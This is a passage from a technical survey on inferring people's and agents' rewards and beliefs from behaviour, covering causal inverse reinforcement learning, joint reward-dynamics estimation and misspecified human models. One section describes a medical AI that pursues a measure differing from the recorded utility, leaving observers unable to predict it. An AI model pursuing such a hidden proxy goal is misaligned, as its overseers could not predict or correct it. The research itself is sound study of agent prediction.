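IRL has the same weakness. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) changes the motorway example so that the driver should accelerate exactly when a nearby car sounds its horn. The drone has no microphone. The driver always follows this rule, so every combination of action and traffic in the footage has a reward of 1. An ordinary IRL method therefore infers a constant reward, under which accelerating makes no difference, and the policy it derives earns 0.5 on average.

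Their alternative considers every structural causal model $M$ that fits both the demonstrations and an assumed causal diagram. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of these models, and let $Y$ now stand for the reward. The learner then solves

$$\min_\pi \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \; \mathbb{E}_M[Y] - \mathbb{E}_M[Y|do(\pi)]$$

The expression inside measures how far the learner's policy falls short of the expert's performance. The learner picks the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall. If that shortfall is zero or less, the policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert. When a suitable set of visible variables exists, the problem reduces to one that existing IRL algorithms can solve.

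The learner gets a safe policy but does not learn what the expert values. Many models with different reward functions stay in $\mathcal{M}$, and the learner never has to choose between them.

Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, do try to recover doctors' values. They first estimate what each treatment would do to a patient with a given history, correcting for the fact that doctors choose treatments in response to that history. They then model the reward as a weighted sum of the predicted outcomes. For a cancer patient, the outcomes might be the size of the tumour and the severity of side effects:

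$$R(h,a) = w_u\,\mathbb{E}[\text{tumour size} \mid h, do(a)] + w_z\,\mathbb{E}[\text{side effects} \mid h, do(a)]$$

Here $h$ is the patient's history. Both weights should be negative, and a larger $|w_u|$ indicates a doctor who treats more aggressively.

This requires every treatment to have some chance of being chosen at each step, and the records to include everything that affects both the choice and the outcome. The second condition fails in the example with unrecorded severity. Even when it holds, the weights describe what doctors value only if the doctors expect the outcomes the method estimates. A doctor who overestimates how much a drug shrinks tumours will seem to care unusually strongly about shrinking them. Bica and colleagues say they don't assume doctors actually make these calculations, and only offer a way to understand how doctors effectively behave.

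### What the person thinks causes what

People can also be wrong about causes. Suppose a hospital manager sees the doctor's records, in which 61% of treated patients and 85% of untreated patients survived, and has to decide whether to keep buying the drug. A manager who thinks that nothing else links treatment to survival will expect the drug to do harm. One who also has data on severity, and knows that it affects both treatment and survival, will expect a benefit. If both managers value survival at 10 and choose by the softmax rule with $\sigma = 1$, the first will keep buying the drug 8% of the time and the second 85% of the time.

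*Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) models people as interpreting a data set using a fixed causal graph of their own, which may be wrong. According to the survey *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), choices based on a single data set can reveal this graph, although they can't distinguish between graphs that are equivalent for prediction. The result requires a known utility function, choices that follow the softmax rule, and a graph in which any two causes of the same effect are directly linked. If the manager's values were unknown, dropping the drug could again reflect either a belief that it does harm or a dislike of spending money on it.

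*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) starts from a person's preferences over a rich set of interventions, without assuming a known utility. The set includes conditional interventions such as "if the interest rate is 5%, borrow a million dollars". If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, the person acts as if maximising expected utility with a causal model, probabilities for the background conditions and a utility for each complete outcome. The paper also shows when the causal model is unique.

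This can reveal what a person thinks causes what, but not how likely they think each background condition is. A complete outcome in the model includes the background conditions, so utility may depend on them. We can therefore rescale the probabilities and utilities together without changing any preference, as with Savage's bets.

### Agents whose utility is known

An observer often knows an artificial agent's utility function because somebody trained the agent on it, so the observer only has to infer the agent's beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much such an agent's behaviour in one environment reveals about what it would do in another.

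They assume the agent chooses what is best according to an internal causal model, which may differ from reality. The agent is grounded in an environment if, for each decision $d$, its model gives the true probabilities of everything that follows:

$$\hat{P}_d(V) = P_d(V)$$

Here $V$ stands for all the variables, $\hat{P}_d$ for the agent's beliefs about what happens if it takes $d$, and $P_d$ for what really happens. Grounding is a form of rational expectations, but it covers only the agent's own decisions in a familiar environment, so the agent may still have false beliefs about what would happen if something else changed.

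Suppose an outside change sets some variables to $z$, and the agent observes $c$ before it decides. Utility $Y$ lies between 0 and 1. For each decision $d$ in the original environment, let $p_d$ be the probability of $z$, $q_d$ the probability of $z$ and $c$ together, and $m_d$ the average utility when both occur. By Theorem 1, an observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

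$$\frac{m_d\,q_d}{1-p_d+q_d} > \frac{1-p_{d^*}+m_{d^*}\,q_{d^*}}{1-p_{d^*}+q_{d^*}}$$

The observer can compute everything in this condition from the agent's behaviour and its results in the original environment. The first fraction is the lowest value the agent could expect from $d$ after the change, and the second is the highest it could expect from $d^*$. If the agent observes nothing before deciding, and utility is either 0 or 1, the condition becomes

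$$P_d(z, Y{=}1) + P_{d^*}(z, Y{=}0) - 1 > 0$$

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of patients are at level 1. These patients all do well on treatment 1, and half of them do well on treatment 0. Among the other 60%, a third do well on either treatment. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1.

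The AI might not choose treatment 1, because its experience doesn't show how the other 60% would respond once the second drug had changed their blood pressure. Its model could therefore predict anything for them. If it predicts that all of them would do well on treatment 0 and none would on treatment 1, the AI expects a success rate of $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$ from treatment 0 and 0.4 from treatment 1, so treatment 1 looks worse by 0.4. If it predicts the reverse, the AI expects 0.2 from treatment 0 and 1 from treatment 1, so treatment 0 looks worse by 0.8.

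The paper's lower bounds are $-0.4$ for the AI's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and $-0.8$ for its preference for treatment 0 over treatment 1. Neither is above zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates, the first bound would have been $0.9 + 0.45 - 1 = 0.35$, and the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. When the decision doesn't affect blood pressure, as here, the observer can rule out a treatment only if more than half of the patients were already at the level that the second drug sets.

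More environments narrow the range. If the AI were also grounded in a hospital where everyone took the second drug, the observer could predict its choice exactly. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out any decision if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what.

They also consider an AI that has learned to pursue something slightly different from the utility that the observer records. If at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the recorded measure are also healthy by the AI's own measure, the bounds loosen to $-0.64$ and $-0.82$. If the observer doesn't know how the two measures are related, both bounds fall to $-1$, and the observer can learn nothing from behaviour about what the AI will do.

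### When competence reveals the world

Some of the same researchers have proved other theorems that look much more optimistic. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that keeps making good decisions after many different changes to its environment. The agent is told what has changed, and the observer knows the utility function. In almost all such tasks, the observer can infer the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect utility from the agent's decisions, including variables the agent can't see.

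The proof uses the points where the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose treatment 1 is better than treatment 0 by 0.3 after one change, and worse by 0.6 after another. If the first change happens with probability $q$ and the second otherwise, the best decision switches when $0.3q = 0.6(1-q)$, at $q = 2/3$. An observer who sees the switch at two thirds learns that the second difference is twice the first. Many such comparisons, combined with the known utility function, give the whole model.

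If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the lost utility when that loss is small. The theorem requires good decisions after a very large set of changes, and it covers only decisions that don't alter the environment variables that affect utility. Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended to decisions that do.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal and keep the environment the same. Their agent can see the whole state, and it receives goals made up of a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The observer can then recover each transition probability $P$ from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

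$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. For example, the agent might have to choose between getting a door to open at most 30 times in 100 pushes and getting it to open more than 30 times. Its choice indicates which goal it can achieve more easily, and changing the number 30 until the choice switches gives an estimate of how often the door opens. For a transition with probability 0.3 and an agent that never falls short, the error is at most 0.065 when $n$ is 101 and 0.0065 when $n$ is 10,001.

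If an agent cares only about the next step, however, Richens and colleagues prove that its policy places no useful limits on the transition probabilities, even if it makes every immediate choice perfectly. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their method still worked for agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state.

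### Why these results are compatible

| | What the observer knows | What it assumes about the agent | What it can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellot and colleagues | Utility, and behaviour in one or a few environments | It chooses best by its own model, which is right about its decisions in those environments | A range for its preferences in a new environment |
| Richens and Everitt | Utility, and decisions after every change in a large class | Its decisions are optimal or nearly so after each change | The causal model of everything that affects utility |
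| Richens and colleagues | The goals, and the policy for each of many goals in one environment | It succeeds nearly as often as possible | The transition probabilities of that environment |

Richens and Everitt take as given the behaviour that Bellot and colleagues try to predict. In the medical example, the observer hasn't seen what the AI does when patients take the second drug, so the AI's preference for treatment 1 could be anywhere from $-0.4$ to 0.8. Seeing the AI choose treatment 1 for these patients would narrow the range to between 0 and 0.8. Seeing where it switches treatments as other changes are mixed in could narrow the range to a single number.

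The two papers also assume different things about the agent's beliefs. Bellot and colleagues allow the agent to be completely wrong about the second drug. Richens and Everitt require the agent to do well after every change, which it could not do reliably if its beliefs about those changes were false.

Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve any goal in its own environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. A medical AI could therefore achieve every goal in its usual hospital and still be wrong about what happens when a drug changes blood pressure directly.

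All three results require the agent's goal to be known or nearly known. Recovering rewards from several environments is the reverse problem, where the observer knows the dynamics and infers the goal. In both cases, the observer starts with the policy and either the goal or the dynamics, and infers the other.

The theorem about goals has a version for believed dynamics. The observer assumes that the agent chooses nearly as well as possible by its own model, rather than that it succeeds in the real world. Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure then recovers that model, even if it is false. An experimenter could in principle use this with people, by giving them goals and watching which option they pursue. But people don't always adopt the goals they are given. Someone offered a prize for keeping a door open might care more about going home early, and the experimenter would then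 misjudge their beliefs about the door.

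## Algorithms that estimate both, and how they performed

Researchers have written several programs that fit rewards, dynamics or both to recorded behaviour. None avoids the trade-off between beliefs and desires. Each fixes part of the problem by assumption, and its results depend heavily on whether that assumption is true.

### Actions as evidence about the world

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, put the whole problem into a single likelihood. Their method looks for the reward function $r$, believed dynamics $B$ and true dynamics $T$ that maximise

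$$\sum_{(s,a,s')} \big[\log \pi_{r,B}(a|s) + \log T(s'|s,a)\big]$$

The sum runs over every recorded step. The first term measures how well the reward function and the beliefs explain the person's actions, and the second measures how well the true dynamics explain the outcomes.

If $B$ and $T$ can differ freely, the two terms share no parameters, and the actions alone can't determine both $r$ and $B$. Herman and colleagues let $B$ and $T$ differ in their equations but set them equal in their experiments. The same dynamics then have to explain both what the person did and what happened next, so the actions are also evidence about how the world works.

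Suppose an ill person can take a drug on each of 100 evenings. They take it twice, and wake up well after one of those evenings. When they skip it, they wake up well 30% of the time. Counting outcomes gives a 50% chance of recovery with the drug, but someone who wanted to recover would rarely skip a drug that good. If recovery is worth 20 to them after discounting, $\sigma$ is 1 and the drug has no other drawbacks, then taking it 2% of the time implies that it cuts the chance of recovery from 30% to about 11%. Maximising the likelihood of the choices and outcomes together gives nearly the same answer, because the 100 choices affect it much more than the two outcomes do. The estimate is about as precise as one from counting the outcomes of 75 doses.

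The learner needs much less data this way if the person is right about the drug. If the person is wrong and the true figure is 50%, the learner adopts the mistake and reports that the drug does harm.

Now suppose hospital records have already established the 50% figure. The mistake then moves from the learner's estimate of the dynamics to its estimate of the reward function. The drug's benefit should be worth $20 \times 0.2 = 4$ to the person, but their log-odds of taking it are $-3.9$, so the learner concludes that they dislike taking it and assigns that action a reward of $-7.9$. If the reward function can depend only on health, the learner must conclude that the person wants to stay ill.

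Herman and colleagues tested their method on a simulated traveller crossing a satellite image divided into squares. A move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% in the forest, so the traveller had to choose between short cuts through the forest and longer but more reliable routes. The reward was a weighted sum of two known features: the brightness of the square, which favoured roads, and whether it was the goal.

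The program starts with dynamics that it gets by counting, solves for the traveller's policy, and adjusts every unknown in the direction that makes the record more likely. For any number $\theta$ that the dynamics depend on, the effect on a recorded action is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a|s)}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial \theta} - \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s)\,\frac{\partial Q(s,a')}{\partial \theta}$$

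Let $\theta$ be the chance of a failed move in the forest. A higher $\theta$ lowers the value of the short cut more than it lowers the value of the detour, so each recorded detour raises the estimate of $\theta$, even if the traveller never enters the forest.

A detour could also mean that the traveller dislikes dark squares. The program can separate the two explanations only because it makes strong assumptions about their form. It assumes that brightness affects the reward in the same way everywhere, and that each kind of move works in the same way throughout the forest. Nine sets of probabilities describe all the dynamics, with one for each direction in each terrain and one for staying put.

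The joint method estimated the dynamics and the policy more accurately than two IRL methods that got their dynamics by counting. When trained on more than three demonstrations, it also predicted new ones significantly better. When the researchers transferred the learned rewards and dynamics to a second map, the advantage was significant with more than 12 demonstrations. The traveller in these tests knew the true dynamics, so the results show that the method needs less data when people's beliefs are right, but not whether it can find a false belief.

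### Crediting people with wishful thinking

Reddy and colleagues wanted to find false beliefs, so they held the goals fixed instead. Their program watches someone attempt several tasks whose reward functions it already knows. It also knows the true dynamics, and it assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same throughout. Each task $i$ has its own action values, but all of them depend on the same $B$:

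$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} B(s'|s,a)\,\big[r_i(s,a,s') + \beta V_i(s')\big]$$

The program searches for the $B$ that makes the person's actions most likely under the softmax rule. In practice it adjusts $B$ and the action values together, penalizing the squared amount by which they violate this equation. It doesn't use the recorded outcomes.

With data from only one task, the beliefs that best fit a person's actions can be absurd. Reddy and colleagues warn that the program may infer that the person believes every action leads straight to the best state, such as the target in a navigation task. If the person literally believed this, all actions would seem equally good, and a softmax model would predict random choices. To fit someone who favours certain actions, the program has to infer that they expect better results from those actions than from the rest, but the expectations it infers can still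 be wildly unrealistic.

Suppose a player in a long corridor has a left key and a right key, and must reach a flag some way to the left. The player presses left 90% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2.2. These choices fit more than one belief about what the keys do. The natural explanation is that the player thinks the left key moves them one step left. But if reaching the flag is worth 10 more than being anywhere else, the choices also fit a player who thinks the left key is 22 percentage points more likely than the right key to carry them directly to the flag.

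The first remedy is to use more tasks. If the flag is in a different place to the left in each of ten tasks, and the player behaves the same way each time, the left key would need a 22-point advantage for each place. Its probabilities would then have to add up to at least 220%, but they can't exceed 100%. This explanation can therefore account for at most four flags, while "left moves me one step left" accounts for all ten.

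The second remedy is to restrict the beliefs themselves. Reddy and colleagues assume that the person expects each action to do what some real action does:

$$B(s'|s,a) = \sum_{a^*} T(s'|s,a^*)\,f(a^*|s,a)$$

Here $f(a^*|s,a)$ is the weight the person gives to the real effects of action $a^*$ when predicting what action $a$ will do in state $s$. The model can then represent someone who confuses the left key with the down key, but not someone who thinks a key jumps across the board. The restriction also rules out any misconception people really have that doesn't take this form.

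They tried both remedies on simulated players who confused the four keys on a grid of 49 squares. Any square could be the target, so there were up to 49 tasks, with 1,000 demonstrations of each. The learned beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. Restricting the beliefs helped when the player confused the keys in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied from square to square.

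In another simulation, a player used keys that controlled a moving point's acceleration. The player thought that the keys controlled velocity and that the point had no inertia, so the point overshot the target or swung back and forth around it. From 49 tasks, the program correctly recovered both mistakes. It had to find only eight numbers, which described how position and velocity respond to each other and to the keys.

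Once the program has learned someone's beliefs from tasks with known goals, it can use those beliefs to infer an unknown goal. On the grid, ordinary IRL failed to learn the rewards of a player who mixed up the keys, but it learned them accurately when it used the player's estimated beliefs instead of the true dynamics.

Reddy and colleagues also tried a variant of Herman's method that learned the rewards and the beliefs together, without any tasks with known goals. It did better than chance but much worse than their own method, and they connect the poorer performance to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Their method can in principle run with unknown rewards too, but they say that "this relaxation usually makes learning the correct internal dynamics too difficult".

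### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Simulated players have the kind of false belief that the researchers gave them. To see whether real people have it too, Reddy and colleagues asked 12 volunteers to play Lunar Lander. The game had nine possible landing sites, each of which served as a task. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with the program's help and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first.

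The game's physics depend on seven settings, including engine power and game speed. The program represented a player's beliefs as a mixture of 100 random combinations of these settings. Game speed mattered much more than the others, and the players' actions made most sense for a game that ran more slowly than the real one. The players seemed to underestimate gravity, and often hit the ground.

With help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. The craft also moved 30% more slowly on average, and players made 84 actions a minute instead of 18.

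Reddy and colleagues take this success as a reason to trust the inferred beliefs. The success is good evidence that the program helped, but weaker evidence about what the players believed. A player who knew exactly how fast the craft would fall but couldn't react in time might play in much the same way, and a slower craft would help them too. Reddy and colleagues also note that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

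The program also assumed that players' goals matched the game's reward function, which penalizes speed and tilt along the way. It would therefore have mistaken a player who enjoyed a fast descent for one who misjudged gravity.

The inferred beliefs may not have been very specific to each player either. The model that helped each player came from earlier players' unassisted rounds, and when the researchers later fitted a model to each player's own rounds, they got the same one. All 12 players may have misjudged the game in the same way, or the game may have been too fast for them.

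### Foragers with the wrong idea of their food supply

Neuroscientists cannot tell an animal what to want, so they have to infer its rewards as well as its assumptions about the world. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) estimates both together by supposing that the animal acts almost optimally given those assumptions, which may be wrong.

The simulated forager moves between two boxes in which food appears and disappears at random. It can't see inside, and a coloured light on each box gives only an unreliable clue, so it has to estimate whether a box contains food now. This estimate changes from moment to moment. The forager also has fixed beliefs about how quickly food appears and disappears, called the believed dynamics.

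In the first box, food appeared with probability 0.15 at each step and disappeared with probability 0.05. The forager assumed 0.2 and 0.1. Leaving aside the lights, it would think there was a 44% chance of food three steps after emptying the box, when the true chance was 37%. Food added 1 to the forager's reward, and resting in the middle added 0.2. Opening a box subtracted 0.3, and each step of travel subtracted 0.2.

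The learner saw the lights, the forager's position and actions, and the food it found over 5,000 steps. It didn't see the forager's estimates of what was in the boxes, so it alternated between two calculations. It used a guess at the unknown numbers to work out what the forager probably thought at each step, then improved the guess to make the forager's actions more likely.

This can work because the learner is given the task's structure and has to estimate only about ten numbers. Its candidate reward functions exclude the log-policy, which would fit the actions under any beliefs. Opening a box always carries the same penalty, while the forager's believed chance of finding food rises with the time since its last visit, so the timing of visits can help separate the penalty from the beliefs.

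The estimates were close to the true values, and the remaining errors tended to cancel out. The inferred forager expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the real forager did, but it also had a higher penalty for opening the boxes. For a single visit, with food worth 1, a 44% chance of food and a penalty of 0.30 give an expected gain of 0.14, as do a 50% chance and a penalty of 0.36.

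Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to limited data and say more data would reduce them. They also simulated a forager with the inferred numbers and found that it behaved very much like the original. This match is reassuring for prediction, but when errors in beliefs and costs cancel out, similar behaviour is weak evidence that either is right.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to smooth movement. It used a virtual-reality task from existing neuroscience experiments, in which a firefly flashes briefly on the ground and the subject must steer to where it was and stop. There are no landmarks, so the subject must track its position from the apparent motion of the ground.

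Solving this task separately for every set of assumptions and rewards would take too long, so Kwon and colleagues trained one neural network to act well under all of them, with the assumptions and rewards as part of its input. They could then adjust these inputs until the network's behaviour matched the subject's. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they assumed that the learner couldn't see the subject's noisy impressions of its own motion, so the learner averaged over 50 simulated versions of those impressions.

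The method closely recovered the parameters behind a simulated subject's behaviour from 500 trips, each with 5 to 15 recorded steps. As in the foraging study, the subject was one of the near-optimal agents that the learner was searching through. The results show that the method can find the right answer when the candidates include it. An animal's behaviour might not match any of the candidates, and its true beliefs aren't available for comparison.

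### Learning the planner itself

All these programs assume the softmax rule, or something close to it. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner from data, including any biases. They used a neural network whose layers approximate the Bellman calculation with adjustable weights. When the rewards are known, a program can tune the weights until the network's policies match a person's. It can then freeze the weights and adjust its estimate of an unknown reward function until the network's output matches what the person did.

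The learner needed a further assumption to rule out the sign flip. In one version, it knew the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. In the other, it knew none of the rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal. It first trained the planner network to copy simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

The tests used 12 simulated demonstrators in small mazes. They included an optimal one, some that gave in to nearby temptations or looked only a few steps ahead, and some that were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half also chose with softmax noise. To score each method, Shah and colleagues had an optimal planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured what fraction of the greatest possible true reward it earned.

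| Method | Reward earned, average of 12 demonstrators | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal person | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume softmax choice | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either standard model. Without the extra assumption (last row), the learner predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves in new mazes better than any other method in the table. But it earned the same 2.6% for each of the 12 demonstrators, which suggests that its inferred rewards contained almost no information about what any of them wanted.

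Learning both helped little when the demonstrator had false beliefs about the dynamics. When the demonstrator was overconfident and chose noisily, learning both from an optimal start earned 86.3%, compared with 84.1% from assuming softmax choice. When the demonstrator was overconfident but chose without noise, the same method earned 86.7%, slightly less than the 87.5% from assuming an optimal demonstrator.

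Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of its flexibility. When they replaced it with an exact calculation, the reward earned from watching the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1%, from 86.9% and 88.5% with the two learning methods. The exact calculation also did better for every other demonstrator without noise, even though it ignored their biases. But it earned only 8.7% for the unbiased demonstrator with softmax noise, so it helped only when its assumption about noise was roughly right.

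### Learning from treatments that doctors avoid

In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024) return to estimating the true dynamics from the choices of someone who knows them. Their main method takes the reward function as given, which they consider reasonable in medicine because doctors can more easily say which outcomes are good than how a body will respond to treatment.

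They don't use the softmax rule. A doctor may use several treatments that seem about equally good without ranking them, and avoid the rest. If the doctor's records show treatments $a_1$ and $a_2$ in some state, but never $a_3$, the dynamics must satisfy

$$|Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)| \le \epsilon, \qquad Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_3) \ge \epsilon, \qquad Q(s,a_2) - Q(s,a_3) \ge \epsilon$$

where the researcher chooses the threshold $\epsilon$. Suppose the records show that 60% of patients recover on drug A, and that doctors never prescribe drug B. If recovery is worth 10, $\beta$ is 0.9 and $\epsilon$ is 0.9, then drug B can cure at most 50% of patients. Counting would say nothing about drug B, since nobody took it.

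Infinitely many dynamics satisfy these conditions. One version of the method picks the dynamics closest to the counts. The Bayesian version draws many samples that satisfy the conditions, which shows how uncertain the estimate is and helps predict whether it will be useful for a different goal.

An earlier simulation in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2023) shows that more data of the same kind isn't enough, because some actions never appear in an expert's records, however long they are. In a world with 15 states and a perfect expert, planning with dynamics estimated from counts found the best action in 67% of states after 15 demonstrations and in 83% after 300. With the constraints, the figure was 100% in both cases, but this was guaranteed, because the constraints require the expert's action to come out best.

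The later work also tests the methods on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. In every state, plans based on the new method used a treatment that the doctors had also used there, compared with 56% of states for Herman's method and 52% for counting. Again, the constraints guarantee the new method's agreement with the doctors. When the researchers changed the reward function, the figures were 97%, 68% and 58%. The new method took about 2 seconds, compared with 118 for Herman's. None of these figures shows whether patients would have done better, because nobody knows the true dynamics of their illness.

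In the simulations, which allow a direct check, the estimated dynamics improved much less than the decisions. On a grid of 25 squares, the total error in the estimated probabilities was 141.4 with counting, 137.6 with Herman's method and 137.1 with the constraints. Yet counting led to near-optimal actions in 37% of states, compared with 65% for both Herman's method and the constraints, and 78% for the Bayesian version. A learner that knows which actions an expert avoids can often avoid them too, without knowing much about what those actions would do.

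The method relies on the experts being right. If doctors avoid drug B because of an old and mistaken study, the constraints lead the method to infer that the drug really is worse. Reddy and colleagues would treat the same prescriptions as evidence of what the doctors believe, and would need another source for what the drug really does. In short records, a treatment may be missing only by chance, but the method still treats it as inferior.

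For fields such as robotics, where the reward function is harder to specify, Benac and colleagues also offer a version that learns the rewards and the dynamics together. They report that it performs about as well as the version given the true rewards. But good decisions on the original task don't show that the learned rewards and dynamics are correct. Changing the goal while keeping the learned dynamics, as they did with the intensive-care records, is a harder test, because matching errors in the rewards can no longer cancel errors in the dynamics.

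## What happens when the assumed model of the person is wrong

Every method that recovers rewards or beliefs assumes something about how people choose, and real people never fit that assumption exactly. How much a small error in the assumption distorts the results therefore matters as much as the theorems about what a learner could recover if the assumption were correct.

Suppose a learner assumes that a person turns rewards into behaviour using planner $f$, but the person uses planner $g$. A person with reward function $R^*$ then follows the policy $g(R^*)$, and the learner infers a reward function $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. If $f$ and $g$ differ, the learner's model is misspecified. The model may be of the right type but have a wrong parameter, such as a discount factor of 0.9 for someone whose discount factor is 0.8. Or it may be of the wrong type, such as a softmax planner with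 an unlimited horizon for someone who looks only three steps ahead. A learner that assumes rational expectations has a misspecified model of anyone with false beliefs about the dynamics.

### Assuming softmax choice when the person is biased

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people to measure how much harm such errors do. Testing real people would have required knowing their true rewards, which can't be found without assuming something about their biases.

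They created each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation. To simulate an illusion of control, for example, they raised every true probability to a power $n$ and rescaled the results to add up to one. With $n = 2$, someone whose move succeeds 80% of the time believes it succeeds 94% of the time. Other simulated people were optimistic, looked only a few steps ahead, felt losses and gains unequally, or cared only about the best moment of an experience.

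The learner watched each person for up to 30 steps in random worlds with ten states and two actions, then used Bayes' rule to assign probabilities to 64 candidate reward functions. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true candidate. A learner that ignores the person and gives every candidate a probability of 1/64 has a log loss of 4.16. A learner that wrongly assumed softmax choice could do worse than this.

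In one of their small grids, one reward is near the person and another is further away. Someone who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the near reward and walks to it, even if the far one is much larger. The learner assumes the person is a softmax chooser, who would take that path only if the far reward were not much larger, so it concludes that this is the case. It becomes more confident each time the person repeats the walk.

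In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong parameter did much better than one that assumed softmax choice. Some simulated people looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, while others had a discount factor that was too low. A learner that mistook one of these forms of short-sightedness for the other still did better than one that ignored short-sightedness. But each simulated person had only one bias, and real people have several at once.

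### Why a known bias can reveal more than perfect choices

When the learner knew a person's bias exactly, it often inferred the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. Every type of bias except the one that distorts gains and losses had this effect for at least some strengths of the bias.

A rational person's behavior can reveal less about their reward function than an irrational person's, because a rational person may do the same thing under many different reward functions. In a simulated driving task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they valued speed. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. The learner had four candidate reward functions. Watching the three-step driver gave it about one bit of information, enough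 to cut four equally likely candidates to two, while watching the seven-step driver gave it almost none.

Chan and colleagues prove that in some worlds, a perfectly rational person's policy reveals nothing about the reward, while a softmax chooser's policy reveals it completely. For example, if one option is better than another by 1, 2 or 3, a rational person always picks it, but a softmax chooser with $\sigma = 1$ picks it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time.

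Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. They haven't tried this with people, and the robot would benefit only if it had a precise model of the bias.

### How much a small error can cost

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether the inferred reward is close to the true one when the model of the person is almost right, meaning that its predictions are close to what the person does. They measure the gap between the predicted and actual choice probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are identical.

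Hong and colleagues first show that a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal, they can take any model and any set of recorded actions and construct a person who differs from the model by as little as they like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible. This person is unusually likely to choose actions in a tiny range around each recorded one. These ranges are too narrow to add much to the person's overall difference from the model, but they contain all the learner's data. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

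Their second answer is a guarantee that holds under further conditions. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that describe the true reward function, and $\tilde\theta$ the learner's estimate of them. Let $D$ be the average KL divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions for the true reward, over the states the person visits. Then the expected squared error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

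The constant $c$ comes from strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of $\theta$, to curve downwards at a rate of at least $c$ everywhere. With unlimited data, the model at $\theta^*$ fits the person's choices worse than a perfect model would by $D$, so the best fit, $\tilde\theta$, can improve on $\theta^*$ by at most $D$. If $\theta^*$ is at distance $d$ from $\tilde\theta$, the curvature means it must fit worse than $\tilde\theta$ by at least $cd^2/2$, so $cd^2/2$ is at most $D$.

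The constant matters because it measures how strongly choices respond to rewards. Suppose a person values recovery at 2 and knows that a pill raises their chance of it by 0.2. They dislike swallowing pills, which they value at -0.04, but the learner's model leaves this out. With $\sigma = 1$, their log-odds of taking the pill are 0.36 instead of 0.4, so the learner infers that they value recovery at 1.8. If the pill raises the chance of recovery by only 0.02, the log-odds are zero instead of 0.04, and the learner concludes that the person doesn't care about recovery. In both cases, the dislike that the model omits changes how often the person takes the pill by only about one percentage point.

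Strong log-concavity can also fail completely. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when a certain reward is low or high, but not when it is in between, so someone who goes up could have either a low or a high reward.

For false beliefs, they prove a bound on $D$ itself. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between the person's believed dynamics and the ones the learner assumes, adding up the differences in probability over all next states. If there are $|A|$ actions and no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, then

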